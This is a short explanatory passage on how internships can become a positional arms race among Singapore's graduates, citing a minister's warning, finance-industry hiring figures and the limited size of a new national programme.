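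Ong Ye Kung, the health minister, has warned that internships can become an arms race that raises the standard for everyone. If 100 graduates compete for 80 jobs and only half have done an internship, those 50 have a clear advantage. Once all 100 have done one, 20 still miss out, and the months they all spent on internships no longer give anyone an advantage. The share of new hires in Singapore's finance industry with internship experience rose by more than 6 percentage points between 2020–22 and 2023–25, according to *Seeking a job in finance?* (Pathmanathan, 2026).

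The race is not entirely wasteful, because interns learn something. If placements make graduates productive sooner, some firms will hire 85 of them instead of 80. An internship that only shows that a student could get one adds no jobs. Placing every student with an employer as part of the course would at least stop experience from depending on contacts or family money. Singapore's new programme has about 1,000 places a year, enough for fewer than 2 per cent of each year's graduates, so for now it will mostly give participants a head start over the rest.
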